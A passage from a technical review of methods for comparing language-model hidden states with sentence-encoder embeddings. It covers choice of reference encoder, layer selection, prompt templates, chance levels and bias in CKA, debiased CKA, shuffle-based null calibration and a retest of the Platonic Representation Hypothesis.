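| Reference | Correlation, all four methods | Averaged over 50 sentences | Single fixed prompts | Neighbour overlap, $k=5$ |
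|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.51 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.20 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The same hidden states match "meaning" very well or hardly at all, depending on the reference encoder. Which reference matches best also depends on the score. FastText's correlation with the hidden states is nearly twice BERT's, but BERT shares slightly more of the five nearest neighbours with them.

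How one measures layer depth can also matter. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the curves by layer number, the match with forced choice under sentence averaging peaked at layer 42. Only one of the eight models, Gemma 2 9B, has 42 layers, so that peak reflects a single model. Measuring depth as a percentage is safer when models have different numbers of layers.

All of this evidence comes from individual common nouns. A model can store much of a noun's meaning with the word, but it has to assemble a sentence's meaning from many tokens, so there is no reason to expect the figures of 30% and 72% to carry over to sentences. The BERT reference is the word's final-layer vector in a short frame beginning "This is a", not a sentence encoder's output, so the correlation of 0.11 doesn't indicate how BGE M3 would do.

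### The token and the prompt

The layer where probes do best also depends on the kind of meaning being tested. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained linear probes on very short texts, such as "A church and organ", in the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B. Probes for a feature of one object, such as whether it is edible, did best in layers 2 to 7. Those for whether two things are related did best in layers 8 to 12, and those for whether a four-part analogy holds in layers 10 to 15. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, relations and analogies each had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33, so choosing a single layer for relations would miss one of them. The dip between the peaks was clearest in what the attention and feed-forward steps add to the hidden state.

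Bogdan then put about 100 words of filler after the target text and probed the last word of the filler. The probes still did better than chance, but their peaks moved to deeper layers, to around layer 35 in the larger model. Filler placed before the target text made almost no difference to accuracy, so the shift probably happens because the information needs more layers to reach a later token, not because the text is longer. The colon in in-context learning also gets its content from earlier tokens through attention, so a peak there shows the layer at which the content has arrived. The model may have worked out that content several layers earlier, at the words themselves.

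For whole sentences, the prompt can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues report how well vectors from Llama 2 7B reproduce human ratings of sentence similarity on the STS Benchmark, a standard test. The last token's final hidden state scored 45.7 out of 100 when the model received only the sentence, and 75.3 when it received the sentence in a template requesting its meaning in one word. The same change raised Qwen 3 8B's score from 28.5 to 67.8.

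The template works because it makes the next token depend on the sentence's meaning, so a state that predicts that token well must reflect the meaning. But the higher score describes what the model can represent when prompted to. Testing a claim about how the model processes a sentence during another task requires hidden states from that task.

### Attention values instead of hidden states

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of final hidden states as sentence vectors to pretraining. The pretraining loss can be read as a contrastive loss that pulls the final hidden state towards the output vector of the token that follows and pushes it away from the output vectors of all other tokens.

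They look for sentence meaning elsewhere, starting from the philosophical view that a sentence's meaning lies in the conditions under which it is true. Since nobody can list those conditions, they use the range of texts that could plausibly follow the sentence as a substitute. A token influences what follows mainly through its *value vectors*, which are the contents that later tokens copy from it through attention. At layer $l$, the value vector of token $n$ is

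$$v_n^l = \mathrm{LN}(x_n^{l-1})\,W_V^l$$

where LN is the layer's normalisation and $W_V^l$ a learned matrix. Zhang and colleagues average these vectors over all tokens and over a few well-performing layers. They compared the result with several kinds of hidden-state vector on 14 tasks, which include clustering, retrieval, classification and sentence similarity.

| Vector | Average, Llama 2 7B | Average, Qwen 3 8B | STS Benchmark, Llama 2 7B |
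|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, last layer | 33.1 | 23.9 | 45.7 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and selected layers | 33.1 | 32.9 | 12.3 |
| Weighted average over tokens, last layer | 40.5 | 28.0 | 58.0 |
| Last token of the one-word template | 43.6 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Eight different templates combined | 50.8 | 52.7 | 76.9 |
| Attention values, no template | 52.3 | 51.6 | 63.0 |

Without a prompt template, attention values score about 52, while hidden states averaged in the same way score about 33. But hidden-state scores differ from one another almost as much as they differ from attention-value scores. On the STS Benchmark, the task closest to what a sentence encoder measures, hidden states from a template still score 12 to 14 points higher. Attention values are therefore better mainly when the model reads text without instructions.

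Nor do the values contain anything that the hidden states lack. Because the same matrix applies to every token, averaging at one layer gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} v_n^l = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathrm{LN}(x_n^{l-1})\Big)W_V^l$$

The averaged value vector is a fixed linear function of the average of the normalised hidden states. Normalising keeps a few tokens with very long vectors from dominating the average, and $W_V^l$ amplifies some directions and shrinks others. The value vectors arrange the sentences better using the same information. As with a learned map, a simple reweighting can reveal meaning that a kernel score on the raw hidden states misses.

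### Middle layers, late layers and generated text

If the last layer specialises in predicting the next token, earlier layers should make better sentence representations. Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested this in *Layer by Layer* (2025) on 32 embedding tasks, using Pythia and Llama 3 decoders, BERT, and Mamba, which has a different type of architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

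With dozens of layers to choose from, the best one will beat the last partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, which is consistent across tasks and architectures, but the exact position of the best layer is less certain. Zhang and colleagues call reliance on a single fixed layer "brittle". They cite work on decoders that places the best layer at around 85% of depth, but in their own tests of attention values, it varied with the task. In Qwen 3 8B, performance peaked much earlier for reranking search results than for retrieval or sentence similarity.

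Some of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that some studies of layers use a probe, while others use a similarity score between layers, a block of layers, or a geometric quantity such as curvature. Skean and colleagues' results concern task performance, and a layer can perform well without arranging texts the way any particular encoder does.

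The score also changes when the hidden states come from tokens the model generated. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images to the decoder Qwen3-14B. The prompt asked the model to imagine what the scene would look like, and the model then generated 128 tokens. They used debiased CKA to compare its hidden states with representations of the images from DINOv2, an image encoder. Hidden states averaged over the generated tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for those averaged over the prompt.

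Averaging all 128 generated tokens worked better than using any single one, but averaging the prompt tokens only matched the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Generated tokens did well in late layers, whereas prompt tokens did best in the middle layers, as Skean and colleagues would predict. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

Their main comparison uses the final layer for both kinds of token, which puts the prompt at a disadvantage. The generated text can also add details missing from the caption, such as what a power station looks like, and these can improve the match because the reference is a photograph. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when Qwen3 processed text written by another model, OLMo 3. The match first improved and then declined as they averaged over more tokens. In one example, OLMo 3 had placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. The higher score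 may therefore reflect information the model adds about the scene as well as how it represents the caption.

The advantage of the averaged vector disappeared when Wang and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and texts, so averaging alone did not produce it. They chose the wording of their prompt because earlier work had found that sensory cues bring hidden states closer to image encoders. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) varies the prompt and computes neighbour overlap separately for each condition.

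### What the reference brings with it

A sentence encoder's training determines which texts it places close together, and BGE M3's similarity scores often reflect relevance more than synonymy. Hidden states that grouped texts by tone or grammar would score poorly against BGE M3, however well they represented those properties.

Encoders from the same model family tend to produce similar embeddings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) computed CKA between 19 encoders on five collections of documents and found that most were closest to members of their own family. Exceptions included the large English BGE model, which was almost identical to two encoders from other developers, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large, and much closer to them than to the smaller BGE models. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) described the overall shape of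 27 embedding spaces by properties such as dimension and clustering. It also found groups that followed model family, and no convergence as models grew, which Rottach and colleagues attribute to architecture and training data. Naming an encoder may not fully specify the reference, since some encoders offer different embeddings for different purposes. For Google's Gemini encoder, Rottach and colleagues had to choose the version meant for retrieval.

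Encoders also get some relations between sentences wrong. *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (2025) starts from two sentences and a third that expresses only what they have in common. One would expect the third to be closer to each of the first two than they are to each other. Older encoders met this condition more often on average than encoders built from large language models, so a newer and larger encoder is not automatically a better reference. When the encoder gets such a relation wrong, the score misleadingly falls if the hidden states get it right and rises if they make the same mistake.

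The reference encoder usually receives the sentence alone, while the language model reads it after instructions, examples or earlier conversation. If the prompt contains several examples of young people's slang, a good language model should treat the review "This film is sick" as praise. The encoder's vector doesn't change, so the better interpretation can score as a worse match. Similarly, if a model groups reviews by sentiment in one task and by genre in another, a fixed reference cannot match both groupings. Giving the encoder the whole prompt doesn't solve the problem, because its vector then represents the examples as well as the sentence.

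Repeating the analysis with a second encoder from another family is a practical safeguard. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) does this for a different question, how similar different language models' case descriptions of the same invented patient are. The study re-embedded 15,000 descriptions with a BGE encoder in place of MPNet. All the similarities rose and the three prompting conditions kept their order, but the gaps between them changed. With MPNet, the step from the lowest to the middle condition was slightly larger than the step from the middle to the highest (effect sizes of 0.86 and 0.83). With BGE, it was smaller (0.70 and 0.91). If a layer curve behaved the same way, changing the encoder would preserve its general shape but might change which layer has the steepest rise.

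### A score with no natural ceiling

Suppose the CKA between a model's hidden states and a sentence encoder's embeddings is 0.5. The formula's maximum is 1, but we can't tell from that how high the score would be if the hidden states represented the sentences as well as any model could.

Neuroscientists partly address this problem with a *noise ceiling*. Brain recordings are noisy and people differ, so even a perfect model of the brain could not match every person's similarity matrix. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) estimates a range for the best achievable score. The upper end comes from the single matrix that best fits all the subjects, and the lower end comes from predicting each subject's matrix from the others'. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that four common methods of estimating the ceiling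 come out too low in different settings.

A comparison between two models has no such noise, because running a language model again on the same text gives the same hidden states, apart from rounding. The noise ceiling would therefore be 1, but there is no reason to expect two models with different training to reach it. Equal performance does not imply a particular level of agreement either. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) finds groups of networks that perform equally well but agree with one another to different degrees. One group can also perform better than another while its members agree less.

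The agreement between sentence encoders can serve as a substitute. If encoders trained to represent meaning agree with each other only to a certain degree, one can hardly demand more of a language model trained for something else. The idea of comparing encoders this way is not new: Lin and Smith (2019), in *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap*, proposed neighbour overlap for exactly this purpose. Let $S$ be the average score between the hidden states and several encoders, $C$ the average score between those encoders, and $c$ the chance level. A relative match is then

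$$\frac{S - c}{C - c}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 when the hidden states agree with the encoders as well as the encoders agree among themselves.

Published values of $C$ depend heavily on the score. Gorbett and Jana found linear CKA values from 0.595 to 0.881 between embeddings from several vendors. Many pairs of ordinary decoders, with final-layer hidden states averaged over tokens, also scored above 0.5, though on other texts. Caspari and colleagues found high CKA for most pairs of encoders. But when they compared the ten passages each encoder retrieved for a query, most pairs had a Jaccard similarity below 0.5, and even the most similar encoders scored only somewhat above 0.6. For a single query, a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 means that the two lists share between six and seven of their ten passages. A score of 0.6 between hidden states and an encoder could therefore be close to the best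 one can expect for neighbour overlap but mediocre for CKA.

These figures can't be applied directly to another study. Caspari and colleagues looked for passages near a query, whereas a kernel comparison looks for texts near other texts. Overlap also depends on $k$ and the number of texts, so the ceiling has to be measured on the same texts, with the same score and settings. In the in-context learning study, the colon's overlap with BGE M3 was at most about 0.275, with a chance level of 0.125. If a second encoder had an overlap of 0.5 with BGE M3 on those texts, the relative match would be at most 0.40, but if that overlap were only 0.3, the match could be as high as 0.86. Results from only one encoder can't show which is closer to the truth.

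The equivalent check for a learned map is to map one encoder's embeddings onto another's. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) did this with rotations for all 21 pairs of seven encoders. In retrieval, a rotation sometimes worked better than an unrestricted linear map, because it preserved more of a strong encoder's arrangement of the texts.

The choice of encoders also affects the ceiling. Two near-copies, such as the large BGE model and UAE-Large, would push it close to 1 and make any language model look poor by comparison. Encoders that miss the same distinctions would also agree for reasons unrelated to meaning. A language model could even score above the ceiling. Some encoders, such as E5-Mistral, started out as decoders, so the original decoder's hidden states might match them better than another encoder does.

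The word-level results show how much a ceiling can change the interpretation. The cross-model consensus of Schiekiera and colleagues can play this role, since it measures how well other language models match the one under test. Dividing each average correlation by the consensus value for the same extraction method gives:

| Reference | Averaged over 50 sentences | Single fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
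| Forced choice | 61% | 54–58% |
| FastText | 26% | 26–27% |
| Free association | 25% | 23–25% |
| BERT | 14% | 15% |

Averaging over sentences weakened the raw correlation with every reference. Relative to the consensus, the difference almost disappears, and for forced choice it reverses. Averaging seems to have made the hidden states harder to match with anything, including other language models, rather than removing word meaning in particular. The peak's shift from 30% to 72% of depth is a separate effect, which dividing every layer's correlation by the same number cannot remove.

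## Scores produced by chance: sample size, width and number of layers

The relative match depends on a chance level as well as a ceiling. The chance level is low and easy to calculate for neighbour overlap, but it can be very high for CKA. With 512 texts and vectors as wide as those of Llama 3 70B and BGE M3, two sets of random numbers have a CKA of about 0.79. Reporting only the best of many layers raises the score further, even when no layer matches the reference.

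### Why unrelated vectors get a high CKA

Suppose both representations consist of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A text's similarity with itself is then a sum of $P$ squares, where $P$ is the width of the vectors, so it is close to $P$. Its similarity with another text is a sum of $P$ products that are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and the sum has a magnitude of around $\sqrt{P}$. At a width of 8,192, the diagonal entries of the similarity matrix are near 8,192, and the others typically have a magnitude of about 90.

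The matrix is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and so is the matrix of any other set of wide random vectors. The two matrices share only the fact that each text resembles itself more than other texts, but this is enough to produce a high CKA.

The expected sums of squares show how large the effect is. For $n$ texts, the diagonal contributes $n(P^2+2P)$ and the other entries contribute $n(n-1)P$, which makes $n(P^2+(n+1)P)$ in total. When CKA multiplies two unrelated matrices entry by entry, only the diagonals contribute on average, and they add up to $nP_1P_2$. Dividing this by the square roots of the two sums of squares gives

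$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{n+1}{P_1}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{n+1}{P_2}}}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite this approximation from earlier work on the RV coefficient. With 512 texts, the factor is 0.97 for a width of 8,192 and 0.82 for a width of 1,024, and their product is 0.79. More texts lower the chance level, but slowly:

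| Number of texts | CKA of random vectors, widths 8,192 and 1,024 | Chance level of neighbour overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.94 | 0.079 |
| 512 | 0.79 | 0.020 |
| 2,048 | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

The scores in the last column do not depend on the width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that unrelated representations share on average $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours. With $n$ texts, each text has $n-1$ possible neighbours, and $k$ of them are counted in each representation, so a neighbour in one representation is also a neighbour in the other with probability $k/(n-1)$. The researcher chooses $k$ and $n$, whereas the width is fixed by the model. RSA scores for random vectors also stay near zero at any width, because RSA leaves out the diagonal.

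### Effective dimensions matter more than width

Hidden states and sentence embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their chance level is lower than the table suggests. One can calculate the average CKA over all possible re-pairings of the texts exactly. For centred similarity matrices $K$ and $L$, the average numerator is $\mathrm{tr}(K)\,\mathrm{tr}(L)/(n-1)$, and dividing by the usual denominator gives

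$$\text{average shuffled CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio, or effective number of directions. For 512 random vectors, the participation ratios are about 482 at width 8,192 and 341 at width 1,024, which gives 0.79 again. If the hidden states varied in effect along 50 directions and the embeddings along 20, the chance level would be only 0.06.

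All layers of a language model have the same width, but their hidden states may spread over more directions in some layers than in others. Under this formula, the chance level of CKA then differs between layers, so a curve of CKA across layers can rise even if the match with the reference has not improved.

High width also inflates the scores of representations that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that each mix a shared random signal with their own noise, in proportions that make the true CKA $\rho^2$. For a fixed number of texts, the computed CKA tends to 1 as the vectors get wider, whatever $\rho$ is. With a true CKA of 0.25, 512 texts and a width of 8,192 on both sides, the computed CKA would be about 0.96. Subtracting the chance level of 0.94 does not recover the true value, because chance is only 0.06 below the maximum score of 1.

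### Random and shuffled controls

Murphy and colleagues compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, as the approximation predicts, from about 0.07 to about 0.71.

Murphy and colleagues then tested real data from people who had looked at photographs of objects during brain scans. Two convolutional image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, had processed the same photographs. There were 720 images for functional MRI, which measures blood flow, and 1,854 for MEG, which measures magnetic fields. The researchers compared the networks' layers with the brain data in the correct image order, with the same data in shuffled order, and with random numbers of the same shape.

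Ordinary CKA gave high scores even for random numbers. With real brain data, the scores rose from layer to layer, but they rose the same way after shuffling. Data in the correct order scored slightly higher than shuffled data for functional MRI and no higher for MEG. Without the shuffled control, these curves would have looked like evidence that later layers respond to images more as the brain does.

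The shuffled control is the better of the two because it keeps everything about each representation except the pairing. Random numbers have far more effective dimensions than real data, so they make the chance level look too high. Murphy and colleagues also generated random numbers with the mean and spread of each brain measurement and got the same result as with ordinary random numbers. They suggest that CKA responds to a general pattern typical of brain data, which shuffling preserves. The participation ratio offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling leaves it unchanged, while independent random numbers vary in nearly all the available directions even if their means and spreads match the data.

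### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, the remedy is to remove it. Debiased CKA replaces each HSIC term in the formula with an estimate that never compares a text with itself. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the similarity matrices before centring, with zeros on the diagonal. The estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

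The trace sums the products for all pairs of different texts. The other two terms replace the usual centring of the matrices, which would put nonzero values back on the diagonal. Kornblith and colleagues adopted this estimate in an updated version of their paper. Debiased CKA can be negative, and for unrelated representations it scatters around 0.

In the brain comparison, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. It was positive for unshuffled functional MRI data but zero for MEG data. Only the debiased version reproduced the known finding that early visual areas best match early network layers and later areas best match later ones. As Murphy and colleagues shuffled more of the images, the score between the first three layers of ResNet18 and the primary visual cortex fell gradually. The amount of shuffling made no difference for a brain area where debiased CKA showed no match.

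### What debiasing does not correct

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that debiased CKA allows for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of units, such as neurons. This matters when the recorded units are a sample from a larger population. Debiased CKA then comes out too low, by a factor of about

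$$\sqrt{\frac{m_1}{m_1+d_1-1}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{m_2}{m_2+d_2-1}}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of recorded units and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the participation ratios of the full populations. In one of their simulations, two populations with identical geometry each have 300 effective dimensions. With 200 units from each, the factor is 0.40, so a perfect match would score 0.40.

Chun and colleagues found the same effect in recordings from monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain area into two groups, which should match perfectly on average, but both ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1. They propose an estimate that also leaves out every term that pairs a unit with itself, and it was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

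Debiased CKA still depends on the number of recorded units whenever the true similarity is above zero. Murphy and colleagues took its zero score for random matrices as a sign that debiasing removes this dependence, but Chun and colleagues reply that the score is zero because debiasing corrects for the limited number of inputs. With unlimited inputs, ordinary CKA would also be zero for random matrices.

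Sampling coordinates is mostly a minor concern for language models. A researcher has all 8,192 coordinates of a hidden state, so nothing is missing if the question is how this particular layer arranges texts. Even if the coordinates are treated as a sample, the correction is small when there are few effective dimensions. With 50 effective dimensions on each side and widths of 8,192 and 1,024, the correction factor is 0.97. The correction becomes important if a researcher keeps only a few coordinates to save memory, or wants to know what a much wider version of the model would do.

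Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimate of CKA can be free of bias in general when units are a random sample. They imagine a population in which every unit responds to inputs in the same way, called pattern 1. In a second population, a unit follows pattern 1 with probability $p$ and an unrelated pattern 2 otherwise. The true CKA of the two populations is

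$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}$$

In recordings from the second population, only the number of units that follow pattern 1 gives information about $p$. This number has a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimate is a polynomial in $p$. The true CKA is not a polynomial, because of the square root, so no estimate's average can equal it over any range of $p$, though the average can come close.

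The proof does not apply directly to complete hidden states, because they include every unit rather than a sample. But debiased CKA still divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and this ratio can be biased even if all three estimates are unbiased.

Xiong and colleagues study a related measure that avoids the ratio. The squared centred kernel distance is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$$

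with each similarity matrix divided by its number of units. It has an unbiased estimate, and its variance is at most of the order of $\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the sum of one over the number of inputs and one over each number of units. The complexity of the inputs does not affect this rate. The price is that the distance depends on the scale of the vectors. BGE M3's embeddings have length 1, and a decoder's hidden states can be far longer, so the raw distance between them would mainly reflect length. Normalising the vectors first would bring back the difficulty that the distance was meant to avoid. Xiong and colleagues do not recommend their distance over other measures, and for comparing a decoder with an encoder, debiased CKA remains the more practical choice.

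### Calibrating a score against shuffled pairs

Debiasing works only for scores that have a known correction. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure for any score, which they call null calibration. For hidden states and sentence embeddings, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the score $s$ with every text paired correctly.
2. Shuffle the rows of the sentence-embedding matrix, leave the hidden states as they are, and compute the score again. Repeat this $R$ times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 repetitions.
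3. Sort the $R+1$ scores, including the correct one, from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(R+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

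If the two representations are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero in at most 5% of cases, for any width and number of texts. The same shuffles give a $p$-value of $(k+1)/(R+1)$, where $R$ is the number of shuffles and $k$ is the number that score at least as high as the correct pairing. With 200 shuffles, the $p$-value cannot be lower than about 0.005.

With a threshold of 0.80, calibration reduces a raw CKA of 0.85 to 0.25. The change is smaller for neighbour overlap. In the in-context learning study, the colon's overlap with BGE M3 was at most about 0.275. The average over all shuffles is exactly $64/511$, or about 0.125, however the vectors are distributed, so shuffling would have given the same chance level that Cho and colleagues calculated. With 512 texts, shuffled scores should vary little around this average. If the threshold is about 0.13, the calibrated score is about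 0.17.

In simulations with random data, calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and for several kinds of noise. Calibrated CKA also agreed closely with debiased CKA. To test whether width also matters in trained networks, Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different sizes from the same family, always on 1,024 images. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

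Xiong and colleagues object that calibrating a score against a measured zero point does not remove the bias from sampling inputs and units. The objection is fair for scores well above zero. Calibration reliably shows whether a match exceeds chance, but a calibrated score of 0.4 is not an unbiased estimate of anything, and calibrated scores from collections of different sizes are not strictly comparable. When the size of a match matters, it is better to report debiased CKA as well.

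### Reporting the best of 80 layers

Papers often compute a score at every layer and report the highest. Even if no layer is related to the reference, some will score above average by chance, and the highest of 80 scores will usually exceed the highest of 10. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of $M$ chance scores exceeds their mean by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\sigma$ bounds how widely the scores scatter. In a simulation with random layers, the highest CKA was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

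Calibrating each layer separately does not correct for the number of layers compared. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 4 of 80 unrelated layers would pass on average. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass 98% of the time. In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues, the best of the separately calibrated scores still rose with the number of layers.

The remedy is to calibrate the highest score across layers. With the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B and BGE M3 as the only reference, one shuffles the embeddings, computes all 80 scores with that same shuffle, and keeps the highest. Repeating this 200 times gives 200 maxima. One then adds the highest score from the correct pairing, and the threshold is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order. The final rescaling is the same as before.

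Each shuffle must be applied to all layers because their scores are not independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, since each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so a shuffle that gives layer 30 a high score by chance will probably give layer 31 one too. Shuffling separately for each of the eighty layers would give each an independent chance of a high score, so the maxima would be too high and a real match could fail the test.

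The test takes little computing time because shuffling does not change the similarities within either representation, so they can be calculated once and then reordered for each shuffle. On a graphics card from 2017, Gröger and colleagues needed 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for 200 shuffles of CKA and 52 milliseconds for neighbour overlap. For 80 layers, this comes to a few seconds.

Neighbour overlap has the same average chance level at every layer, so taking the maximum over layers doesn't favour any of them. With ordinary CKA, a layer whose hidden states spread over many directions has a higher chance level than the rest. That layer can set the threshold for all layers and hide a real match in one with fewer effective dimensions. Using debiased CKA before taking the maximum largely avoids this.

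The maximum also has to be taken over any other choice made after seeing the scores. A researcher who tries 3 tokens and 2 encoders at 80 layers gets 480 scores, and so has to compute all 480 again for each shuffle and keep the highest.

A significant maximum shows that at least one layer matches the reference better than chance, but not that the highest-scoring layer is the best one, which a claim about a stage needs. A simple check is to choose the layer on half of the texts and score it on the other half. Repeating this with different halves shows how much the chosen layer varies. If it ranges from 25 to 45, the data support a claim about the middle layers but not about layer 34 specifically.

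### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

Gröger and colleagues used this procedure to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so chance alone would produce some of the rise in measured similarity.

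The retest followed the original setup, with 1,024 image-caption pairs. It covered 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, and used the highest-scoring pair of layers for each. Gröger and colleagues then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
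|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

These correlations measure how consistently a score rises with capability, not how much it rises, so they are consistent with Huh and colleagues' finding that the trend in CKA was weak. Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, probably because debiasing corrects each score but not the effect of choosing the best pair of layers.

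Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in CKA largely disappears. This is a little too strong for linear CKA, where the correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, but the value of −0.01 for debiased CKA supports their conclusion. All 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so vision and language models have something in common by either measure. Calibration casts doubt only on whether CKA rises with capability.

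Gröger and colleagues derive the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis from the contrast between the scores. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. There is good evidence for convergence on which items are close, and the pattern recurred when Gröger and colleagues compared language models with video models.

The second half rests partly on CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the exact distances between near neighbours. With a bandwidth of 0.1, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. But this kernel gives two items at a distance of 1 a similarity of $e^{-50}$, and the raw scores were close to 1 for all models, which suggests that nearly every similarity between different items was close to zero. The test could therefore easily have missed a real agreement in distances, because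 so few pairs of items can have contributed to it.

### Shuffling within a class

An ordinary shuffle tests whether the two representations have anything in common. Representations of texts with class labels can pass this test easily, because sorting the texts by label alone can double the overlap score when there are two classes, as with the label tokens in the in-context learning study.

Shuffling sentence embeddings only within groups can separate agreement about classes from agreement about anything finer. Gröger and colleagues mention this restriction as a way to keep the test valid when texts come in clusters, such as several passages from one document. If the groups are class labels, each review swaps its embedding only with reviews of the same class, positive or negative. Each hidden state is still paired with an embedding of the right class, so the shuffle preserves agreement about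 the classes but removes any finer agreement.

Take 512 reviews, half of them positive, and $k=64$. Suppose that a share $q_X$ of each text's neighbours among the hidden states have its own label, and a share $q_Y$ among the sentence embeddings. The average overlap after shuffling within classes is then

$$64\left[\frac{q_X\,q_Y}{255} + \frac{(1-q_X)(1-q_Y)}{256}\right]$$

The first term covers neighbours with the same label, and the second covers those with the other label. If neither representation sorts by label, about half of the neighbours in each have the same label, and the average overlap is the ordinary chance level of 0.125. The average overlap rises to 0.17 if the share is 80% in both representations, and to 0.25 if both sort perfectly. In the 80% case, an observed overlap of 0.18 would be far above ordinary chance but only slightly above what the labels explain.

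The same shuffle works for CKA, RSA and the best score across many layers. Subtracting the shuffled score can also change the shape of a layer curve. If the raw overlap rises up to layer 28 but the excess over the within-class shuffle stops rising at layer 15, the later layers only sharpen the distinction between classes, which is different from encoding more of each text's meaning.

Shuffling within a class controls only for the available labels. Reviews of the same film share names and topics, and two models can represent these similarly without representing the meaning of the reviews similarly. A score above the shuffled control therefore does not rule out similarity that comes from the wording of the inputs.

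### How the choice of texts changes the score

CKA has a true value only for a particular population of texts. Xiong and colleagues define this value using averages over pairs of inputs from some distribution. A different distribution gives a different value, however many inputs one uses.

The earlier sentences about films and restaurants illustrate this. The hidden state holds only the topic, and the reference holds the topic and $w$ times the sentiment. If the two are uncorrelated across the texts,

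$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + w^4\,(V_s/V_t)^2}}$$

where $V_s$ and $V_t$ are the variances of sentiment and topic. With $w=2$ and equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts, CKA is 0.24. If 90% of the texts are favourable, sentiment varies less and CKA rises to 0.57. If all are favourable, it is 1. The models are the same in each case.

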